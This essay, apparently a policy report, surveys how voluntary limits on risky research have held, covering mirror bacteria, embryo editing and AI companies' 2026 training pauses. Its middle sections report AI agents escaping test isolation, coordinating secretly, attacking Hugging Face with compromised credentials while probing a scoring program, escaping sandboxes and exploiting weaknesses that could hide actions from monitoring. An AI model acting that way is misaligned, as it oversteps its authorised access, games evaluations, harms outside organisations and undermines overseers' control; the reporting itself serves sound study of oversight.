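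Bacteria regularly leak into the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. It first detects them with receptors that are themselves chiral and might not bind to a mirror microbe. Immune cells then cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues reason that if these defences mostly failed, even a bacterium with no special ability to cause disease could multiply in the blood or tissues until it killed its host. Animals and plants might have the same weakness.

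Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would also have trouble eating, since much of its food would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and several common bacteria can live on these. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread even if it grew slowly, because little would be killing it.

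Sceptics dispute several steps in this argument. Some point out that glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first thought the danger was exaggerated because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, but he changed his mind after considering the earlier stages of detection. British scientific advisers have also observed that a mirror bacterium's structure might make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language news site KZ24. That would matter less if the bacterium could grow in the spaces between cells, as Adamala and colleagues expect.

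Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, doubts that anyone will build a mirror organism soon or that it would necessarily be dangerous. He told Ornes that it was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity, but he favours more study. Esvelt replies that nobody has made a serious case against the possibility of catastrophe, and that the main uncertainty is which kind of bacterium would be worst.

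Researchers can test part of this dispute without building anything alive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed experiments that would not bring mirror life closer, such as checking how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who works there, told Ireland that the immune question should not be hard to check with a laboratory and some money. A result that contradicted the warning would be especially valuable, because the recommendation depends on the absence of reassuring evidence.

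### Meetings, moratoria and money

Those who signed the *Science* article promised discussions in 2025, and many took place. Ireland reports that participants at the anniversary summit at Asilomar that February signed an appeal against making mirror life unless later studies gave convincing evidence that the dangers were not severe. The Institut Pasteur held a conference in Paris, and the University of Manchester and the US National Academies held meetings or talks. A conference in Singapore reportedly took place in September 2026.

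UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which can only advise governments, went further than the appeal and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for international guardrails well before anyone could create a mirror organism.

Funders' decisions have had a more immediate effect. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, among others, have said they will not pay for research aimed at mirror organisms. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has so far only listed mirror biology as a topic with potential for misuse. The American footnote of July 2026 is stricter because it withdraws federal funding from an entire goal that another federal agency was supporting seven years earlier.

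Ireland reports that the signatories believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarizes a RAND strategy, mentions laboratories that have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both can be true if those laboratories have since abandoned the goal, but no inspection system exists that could confirm they have.

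RAND's strategists argue that waiting for warning signs would offer little protection, because the first successful experiment might already make containment impossible. They want the United States to start by sharing research and risk assessments openly with China instead of forming a bloc of allies. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that scientists and officials often considered self-regulation sufficient until she took them through scenarios such as a political crisis that tempted a government to develop a new weapon. Many then thought the current rules were inadequate.

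### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone in the debate wants to protect research on individual mirror molecules. These molecules cannot reproduce, and they might make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and is less likely to mount an immune response to them. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on this research, or on most work with synthetic cells of natural handedness. They argue that chemists can make the useful molecules without mirror bacteria, so medicine would lose little if such bacteria were never created.

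A rule against only the final step of creating a living mirror organism is easy to state, but it may apply too late. Once most of the parts existed, that step could be comparatively easy, and someone who ignored the rule could take it alone. Adamala and colleagues would therefore also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of certain mirror building blocks, so that creating a mirror organism would always require several expensive and difficult steps.

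The sharpest disagreement is about an earlier stage, the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells. Adamala considers mirror ribosomes a natural place to stop, because she thinks going from a working one to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them because they might make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemistry can. He describes mirror organisms as far beyond present science and sees a fundamental gap between a ribosome and a living cell.

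The disagreement is partly about facts, since experts could in principle estimate how much of the remaining work a mirror ribosome would remove. It is also about who should bear the harm if the line is drawn in the wrong place. Drawing it early may deprive patients of drugs to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen, while drawing it late leaves less room for mistakes. Fady would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but he told Ireland that he could accept them for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put one into a living or synthetic cell. That compromise would preserve the benefit, but it relies on every later user respecting the condition.

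The American policy forbids funding for the creation of mirror organisms and requires review of work that could lead to a prohibited result, but it does not mention ribosomes. Whether a proposal for a mirror ribosome needs review will therefore depend first on how the applicant and her university interpret the policy.

### Why the two cases differ

| | Virus experiments | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
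| Timing | Debate became urgent after two laboratories had obtained the results | Most experts think nobody could build an organism for ten to 30 years |
| Capable laboratories | Many, in several countries | None yet, though several can make mirror molecules |
| Commercial stakes | Modest, though careers and public health grants depend on the work | Small for organisms, potentially large for mirror drugs |
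| Alternatives | Disputed, since supporters think some questions require altered viruses | Chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror cells |
| Clarity of the line | Poor, because researchers must predict how an altered virus will behave | Good for a living organism, disputed for its components |

Timing probably made the biggest difference to how scientists reacted. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had results to defend when the argument began. Adamala and Glass had grants and ambitions, but they could change direction without disowning a finished discovery. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still estimates that mirror life could be created in ten to 30 years, which leaves time to test the fears and negotiate. But Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes George Church, one of the signatories, as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already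 start from the published research.

Whether researchers have alternatives matters almost as much. A chemist can make a mirror drug without a mirror cell while giving up little, but a virologist who studies a weakened or less dangerous virus may not be able to answer her original question. That is one reason the virologists have resisted for so long, and it suggests that funders could steer research better by paying for substitutes as well as withholding money.

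The mirror life case has been easier partly because no company earns money from mirror organisms yet, and the scientists who stopped trying to create them were at least a decade from success. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising a safely contained form of mirror life. If mirror drugs became a large market and mirror bacteria could make them much more cheaply, the present agreement would face its first serious test.

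### What would show that steering had worked

Comparing what funders and laboratories do with what they would have done without the warning would be more informative than checking whether a mirror organism exists in 2030, since nobody expected one by then. The National Science Foundation's 2019 award provides a useful baseline. If a strong team submitted a similar proposal in a few years, and funders in the United States, China and Europe all rejected it or had the team redesign it, that would suggest the warning had changed decisions. Successful steering would also require the rest of mirror chemistry to keep going. If grants, publications and drug trials involving harmless mirror molecules declined sharply, scientists would have suppressed the field instead of steering it.

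For viruses, researchers could take a random sample of funded projects and have independent specialists judge which met the definition of dangerous work. They could then see how many of these the applicants had declared, how many the review body had modified, and whether the modified versions still answered the original questions. The audits in the 2026 policy could provide some of this evidence. If ten projects in a year were wrongly declared harmless and the auditors checked a random quarter of such declarations, they would have about a 94 per cent chance of checking at least one of the ten, though they would still have to recognise the danger. Someone would also need to track work outside the federal system, because a dangerous experiment that moved to a private or foreign laboratory would look like a success in American records.

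The limits should also change with the evidence. The signatories should become more willing to permit mirror ribosomes if experiments find that immune systems detect mirror molecules well, while Zhu and other defenders of mirror ribosomes should accept tighter controls if the experiments confirm the signatories' fears. Both groups could say which results would change their positions before the results are known.

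## Whether voluntary limits hold under competition

An agreement about mirror ribosomes would bind only the laboratories that chose to keep it. Biologists everywhere observed the 1974 moratorium, but it lasted only seven months and cost them little money. A limit is harder to keep when a rival can get ahead by ignoring it, or when someone sincerely believes everyone else is too cautious.

### The unilateralist's curse

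Honest mistakes can defeat a limit even if nobody is greedy. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each do an experiment that would in fact cause more harm than good. They all want what is best for the world, but each studies the question separately and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to proceed. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

When many actors can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity*. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Schubert (2022) gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the curse.

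Repeated decisions raise the chance of a wrong step, just as more competitors do. Five companies that each face such a choice four times a year also make 20 decisions, so if their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong step that year is again 64 per cent.

Sharing information makes each laboratory less likely to be wrong. If it reduced the individual error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance of a wrong step would fall to 18 per cent. Deferring to the group can help even if nobody learns anything new. If a laboratory proceeded only when at least one of the other 19 independently agreed, the chance of a wrong step would be 26 per cent. If it needed at least two others to agree, the chance would be less than 8 per cent.

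Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone, and consider three ways to follow it. The actors could share their evidence and arguments before anyone decides. Each could privately correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead, much as a sensible bidder lowers a bid to avoid overpaying. Or they could accept a norm of deferring to the group's decision even when they disagree with it.

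Deference can also block useful work. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Many advances came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. A rule that lets any laboratory veto an experiment creates the opposite problem. If each of the 20 laboratories has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless experiment, they will block it 64 per cent of the time. The case for conformity is therefore strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and waiting would do little harm.

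The unilateralist's curse would arise even if every actor were altruistic. Competition adds actors who expect to profit from going ahead and may therefore be more inclined to believe that it is safe.

### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so any descendants inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, who included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, declared that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. The statement did not call for a ban, and it had no means of enforcement.

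In November 2018, just before the second international summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV, although there were already safe ways to prevent their father from passing on the virus. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none raised the alarm publicly. Pollack's telephone call had been enough to stop Berg in 1971, but He Jiankui wanted to be first, and he could read some expert advice as permission. To support his project, he cited a 2017 report in which a committee of the US National Academies had written that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions.

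Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, which the scientific community's statement had failed to prevent. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen, China, sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of germline editing. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad support at home. Governments did not adopt the plan. In May 2025 three bodies representing gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium.

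By late 2025, however, at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were openly pursuing embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million from investors and said that it would not proceed to a pregnancy unless research showed that the method was safe. Many countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos, and the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for them since 2015. These laws now probably restrain the companies more than the scientists' statements do, though a company could move to a country without such a law.

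### If-then promises by AI companies

AI companies have made more specific promises than the geneticists did. Mengesha describes their frontier safety policies, which set tests for dangerous abilities and specify what the company must do if a model has them. For instance, if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must protect it from theft and block such uses before releasing it. Anthropic sorts models into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. The policies also name who decides and commit the companies to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing.

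These policies should make breaches easier to recognise, since each company has written down what it will do. But each company sets its own tests and usually applies them itself. Anthropic's approach also allowed for lowering the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, which Mengesha calls a relaxation of commitments. Such a clause lets the least careful developer loosen the limits on the others, much as the most optimistic laboratory decides for all 20 in the example above.

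In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change addresses the concern that careless companies will take the lead if careful ones pause, but the original pledge was meant for exactly that situation. A promise to pause only when the company has a significant lead offers much less protection in a close race.

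### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, which was evaluating several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the agents got onto the internet between 11 and 13 July 2026 and used stolen or compromised credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

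METR investigated the incident and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. Hindustan Times says the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

The damage was small, but Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said the incident had combined, in a real system, the three conditions researchers had long thought could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

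OpenAI had to decide what to do with no rule binding its competitors. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The two-week pause covered one kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had attacked outside organisations, stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

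OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company giving up a commercial product because of a bad test result.

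### "Pacing the Frontier"

In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", researchers at AI companies asked the US government to help coordinate the speed of AI development. Each company could slow down on its own but could not make the others do the same. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated the phrase from the letter's title in an essay.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This was his own extrapolation, and he gave no probability.

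He had thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he argued, researchers could put an extra year or two to good use. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
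2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. The more demanding steps depended on other people. Several industry leaders supported the call to slow down, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, was the most vocal critic of the call. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, suspected that AI companies wanted regulation as a substitute for liability.

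### From October to December 2026

OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and cut off internet access before it resumed training.

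METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

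On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

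OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

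The table lists the main pauses and delays at the two companies.

| Start | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
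| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced with the decision |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### Why some limits held

| | Gene splicing, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Embryo editing, from 2015 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A handful of laboratories | A small group of specialists | Many laboratories and clinics | A few very large companies |
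| Funders' leverage | Strong | Strong | Weak over private money | Investors mostly reward speed |
| Commercial stakes | Almost none yet | Low | Potentially large | Enormous |
| Visibility of a breach | Fairly good, since scientists publish | Fairly good | Poor until a child is born | Poor without inside access |
| Fear of legislation | Strong | Some | Many countries already had laws | Growing, though the president resisted |
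| Result | No known breach | No known breach | At least one serious breach | Each company set its own limits and decided when to lift them |

The limits that held were also short, so these cases cannot show whether they would have lasted for years. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. For example, a new field usually has few laboratories and little money at stake. The cases do suggest why each condition matters.

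Funders have the most direct influence. The NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules through its grants, but this gave it no power over a privately financed embryo-editing company. Anthropic gained public shareholders in November 2026, when its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These shareholders may tolerate a delay, but most presumably bought the shares to make money.

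Voluntary limits are easier to maintain in a small field because fewer people have to agree. If each company independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly proceeding, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent with five companies and 64 per cent with 20. Frontier AI has this advantage over embryo editing because very few companies can afford the largest training runs. But a small field may not be enough when each company thinks the next few months could decide who leads the industry.

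A breach is harder to punish when it is hidden. He Jiankui was caught because he wanted recognition and announced what he had done. A company that secretly trained a model during a pause would have no reason to announce it. Evaluators embedded in companies could help if they see the right records and can tell outsiders what they find.

Fear of legislation helped the scientists at Asilomar agree, but it works less well if one company thinks it can persuade the government to leave it alone. Uncertainty about the danger also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted everyone to cooperate.

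### Two readings of the 2026 pauses

Optimists see the pauses as evidence that competitors can restrain themselves even when it puts them at a real disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, adds that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Both companies used their pauses to do safety work, which the signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted but could not organise.

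Amodei also argues that good practices spread between companies. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a recruit, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators is consistent with this. Anthropic and OpenAI are also both asking for laws that would restrict them.

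Pessimists point out that the companies chose the length, scope and end of every pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that no outsider saw the original date for Anthropic's training run or can check when it begins. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a business risk in its share prospectus, and it kept releasing products during the delay. The newsletter accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the essay appeared, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

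The delays may also have been too small to matter much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that postponing pretraining for six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic's 14-day wait lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These medians come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and from a group that favours a much longer halt.

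Access for evaluators has also been disappointing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but says that the companies have not let evaluators see everything an employee could, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that compulsory audits would be very effective if companies could satisfy them on paper. Amodei himself writes in his essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

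The pessimists are right that the pauses do not yet show that companies will hold back under the hardest conditions. Anthropic's policy since February has been to pause only if it has a significant lead, and by November it was among the leaders. Amodei has said that it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. That was a real sacrifice, but falling behind would be harder. OpenAI's two training pauses followed containment failures that it could hardly ignore. Still, it did stop, and the repairs it made suggest that the September pause was substantive.

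### What would tell between them

The most informative event would be a rival releasing a clearly better model while a company was paused. Optimists would expect the company to finish its safety work anyway, while pessimists would expect it to declare the work complete and resume. Suppose an optimist puts the chance that the company would stay paused at 80 per cent, and a pessimist puts it at 10. If it did stay paused, someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now give the optimist's view a probability of about 89 per cent. A six-week delay by a company near the front is much weaker evidence. If the optimist had put the chance of such a delay at 90 per cent and the pessimist at 60, the same person would move only from 50 to 60 per cent.

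January 2027 will provide an early test of whether voluntary limits hold. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with progress on security. An extension would be stronger evidence that such limits hold if the company had published its security requirements beforehand and METR could confirm whether it had met them. If training started on time, outsiders could not tell whether the company was satisfied with its security or had given in to competition unless they could check its reasons.

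Evaluators could also examine the 14-day waiting period. With access to computing logs, they could see when a model finished training, when staff first used it for capabilities research, and whether staff had relabelled that research as safety work, which the rule exempts. They could check whether Anthropic lengthened the wait towards the 60 days Amodei recommends, and whether OpenAI, Google and xAI adopted a waiting period.

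How companies lobby Congress would also be useful evidence. A company that sincerely wants its rivals bound should support a law with independent inspectors and penalties, even if the law delays its own next model. If it praises such rules in public while its lobbyists work to weaken them, the pessimists' reading becomes much more likely.

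## Whether expert warnings cause panic

Specialists who discover a hazard, such as an evaluator who catches an AI company breaking its own limits, have to decide whom to tell. Some keep quiet because they expect the public to panic. The case for deliberating in private depends largely on whether the public would panic.

People use the word "panic" for at least four different things:

- public fear out of proportion to the danger;
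- hasty legislation;
- loss of funding for useful research;
- distraction from harms that are already happening.

A warning could cause any one of these without the others. The aftermath of Asilomar offers evidence on the first three.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard planned a moderate-containment laboratory for recombinant DNA research in an old building with a chronic ant problem. Some Harvard biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and the dispute reached the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with the university for years. At public hearings that summer, Vellucci warned that the research might produce an incurable disease or even a monster. On 7 July the city council asked for a three-month halt to experiments that needed moderate or high containment, while lower-risk work could continue. It later extended the halt.

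The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, most of them non-scientists. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer and a doctor. The board studied the question for about four months and held a mock trial in which scientists from both sides argued their case. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra safeguards. The council passed the recommendation into law on 7 February. The ordinance also covered privately funded work, which the NIH could not control.

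Some of the fear was excessive. That May, Vellucci asked the National Academy of Sciences whether recombinant DNA research might explain newspaper reports of an orange-eyed creature in a nearby town. But the city's halt lasted only seven months, about as long as the scientists' own moratorium, and the city then adopted rules close to those scientists had written. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Other councils might have handled the matter less well, because Cambridge had unusually many academics who could explain the research to their neighbours.

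### Bills, budgets and a vaccine

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the dispute, describes town meetings, attempts to get court injunctions, and half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety". Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, most of them in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission outside the NIH. Scientists lobbied hard against it, and new experiments suggested that the standard laboratory bacteria were safer than many had feared. Kennedy withdrew his support in autumn 1977, and none of the bills became law.

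Legislators may have changed their minds because the evidence changed, or scientists may have defeated a regulator they did not want. Either way, Congress did not legislate in haste. The controversy took up much of scientists' time, but hearings, lawsuits and failed bills are a normal part of politics.

Warnings do sometimes lead to hasty policy. In early 1976 a new swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn before stopping because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness. The epidemic never came, and this was the false alarm that Hansen and Tickner counted as costing lives. The haste came from officials and their scientific advisers rather than from a frightened public, and about four in five Americans never had the injection.

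Warnings did not cut off funding for recombinant DNA research either. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, during the dispute, and its share price roughly doubled on its first day of trading in 1980. A death did more damage to gene therapy. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial in 1999, regulators halted studies and many investors stayed away for years. AI companies have had no such trouble raising money so far. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in its public offering in the same month that its chief executive called for binding limits on the industry.

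### What frightening headlines do to readers

An experiment can show how people would have felt without a warning, which the historical record cannot. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was, and how great its impact would be.

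The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck alone.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
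|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
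| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, by less than half a point out of ten, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group remained more convinced that AI would cause immediate harms than existential ones.

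The headlines did not cause panic, since even the clearest effect was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But participants read five short items once and answered soon afterwards. Years of alarming news might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

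Apathy may be a more common reaction than panic. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action on AI because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that unemployment, damaged relationships and mental health raise more concern. Extinction messages did poorly even though the researchers, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, were looking for messages that would rouse people.

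A 2015 meta-analysis of research on health and safety campaigns, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people and found that frightening messages usually work. The average person who received one was at about the 61st percentile of those who had not, in attitude, intention or behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. A smoker can follow such advice by quitting, but hardly anyone who reads about a future AI system or a mirror bacterium can do much about it alone.

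### Attention as a limited budget

The distraction argument is stronger when applied to institutions than to individuals, because a person can worry about two things at once but a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee took a similar position, although it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The article adds poorer countries' objection that wealthy ones may attend to imagined future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists.

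*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract money, proponents of the claim would still have to show that the money reduced efforts against present harms.

It also matters whether one measures attention as a share or a total. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month on the risks of AI, one about extinction and nine about present harms. After a prominent warning it runs 15, three about extinction and 12 about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent, but someone worried about biased hiring software might reasonably welcome the three extra stories.

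Warnings may still distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

### Crowds, and the officials who fear them

Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s, and they use "panic" more strictly than newspapers do. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, defined it as flight in which people lose self-control and disregard everyone else. He and his successors found such flight to be rare. People in burning buildings and bombed trains are often terrified, but most look for relatives, help strangers and leave in a fairly orderly way. After the London bombings of 2005, the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues collected survivors'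 accounts and found far more descriptions of help than of selfishness.

People can still react more strongly than officials intend. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The advice applied to about 3,400 people, but some 144,000 left. Most drove to stay with friends or relatives, and leaving was not obviously irrational, since officials were giving contradictory accounts of the danger.

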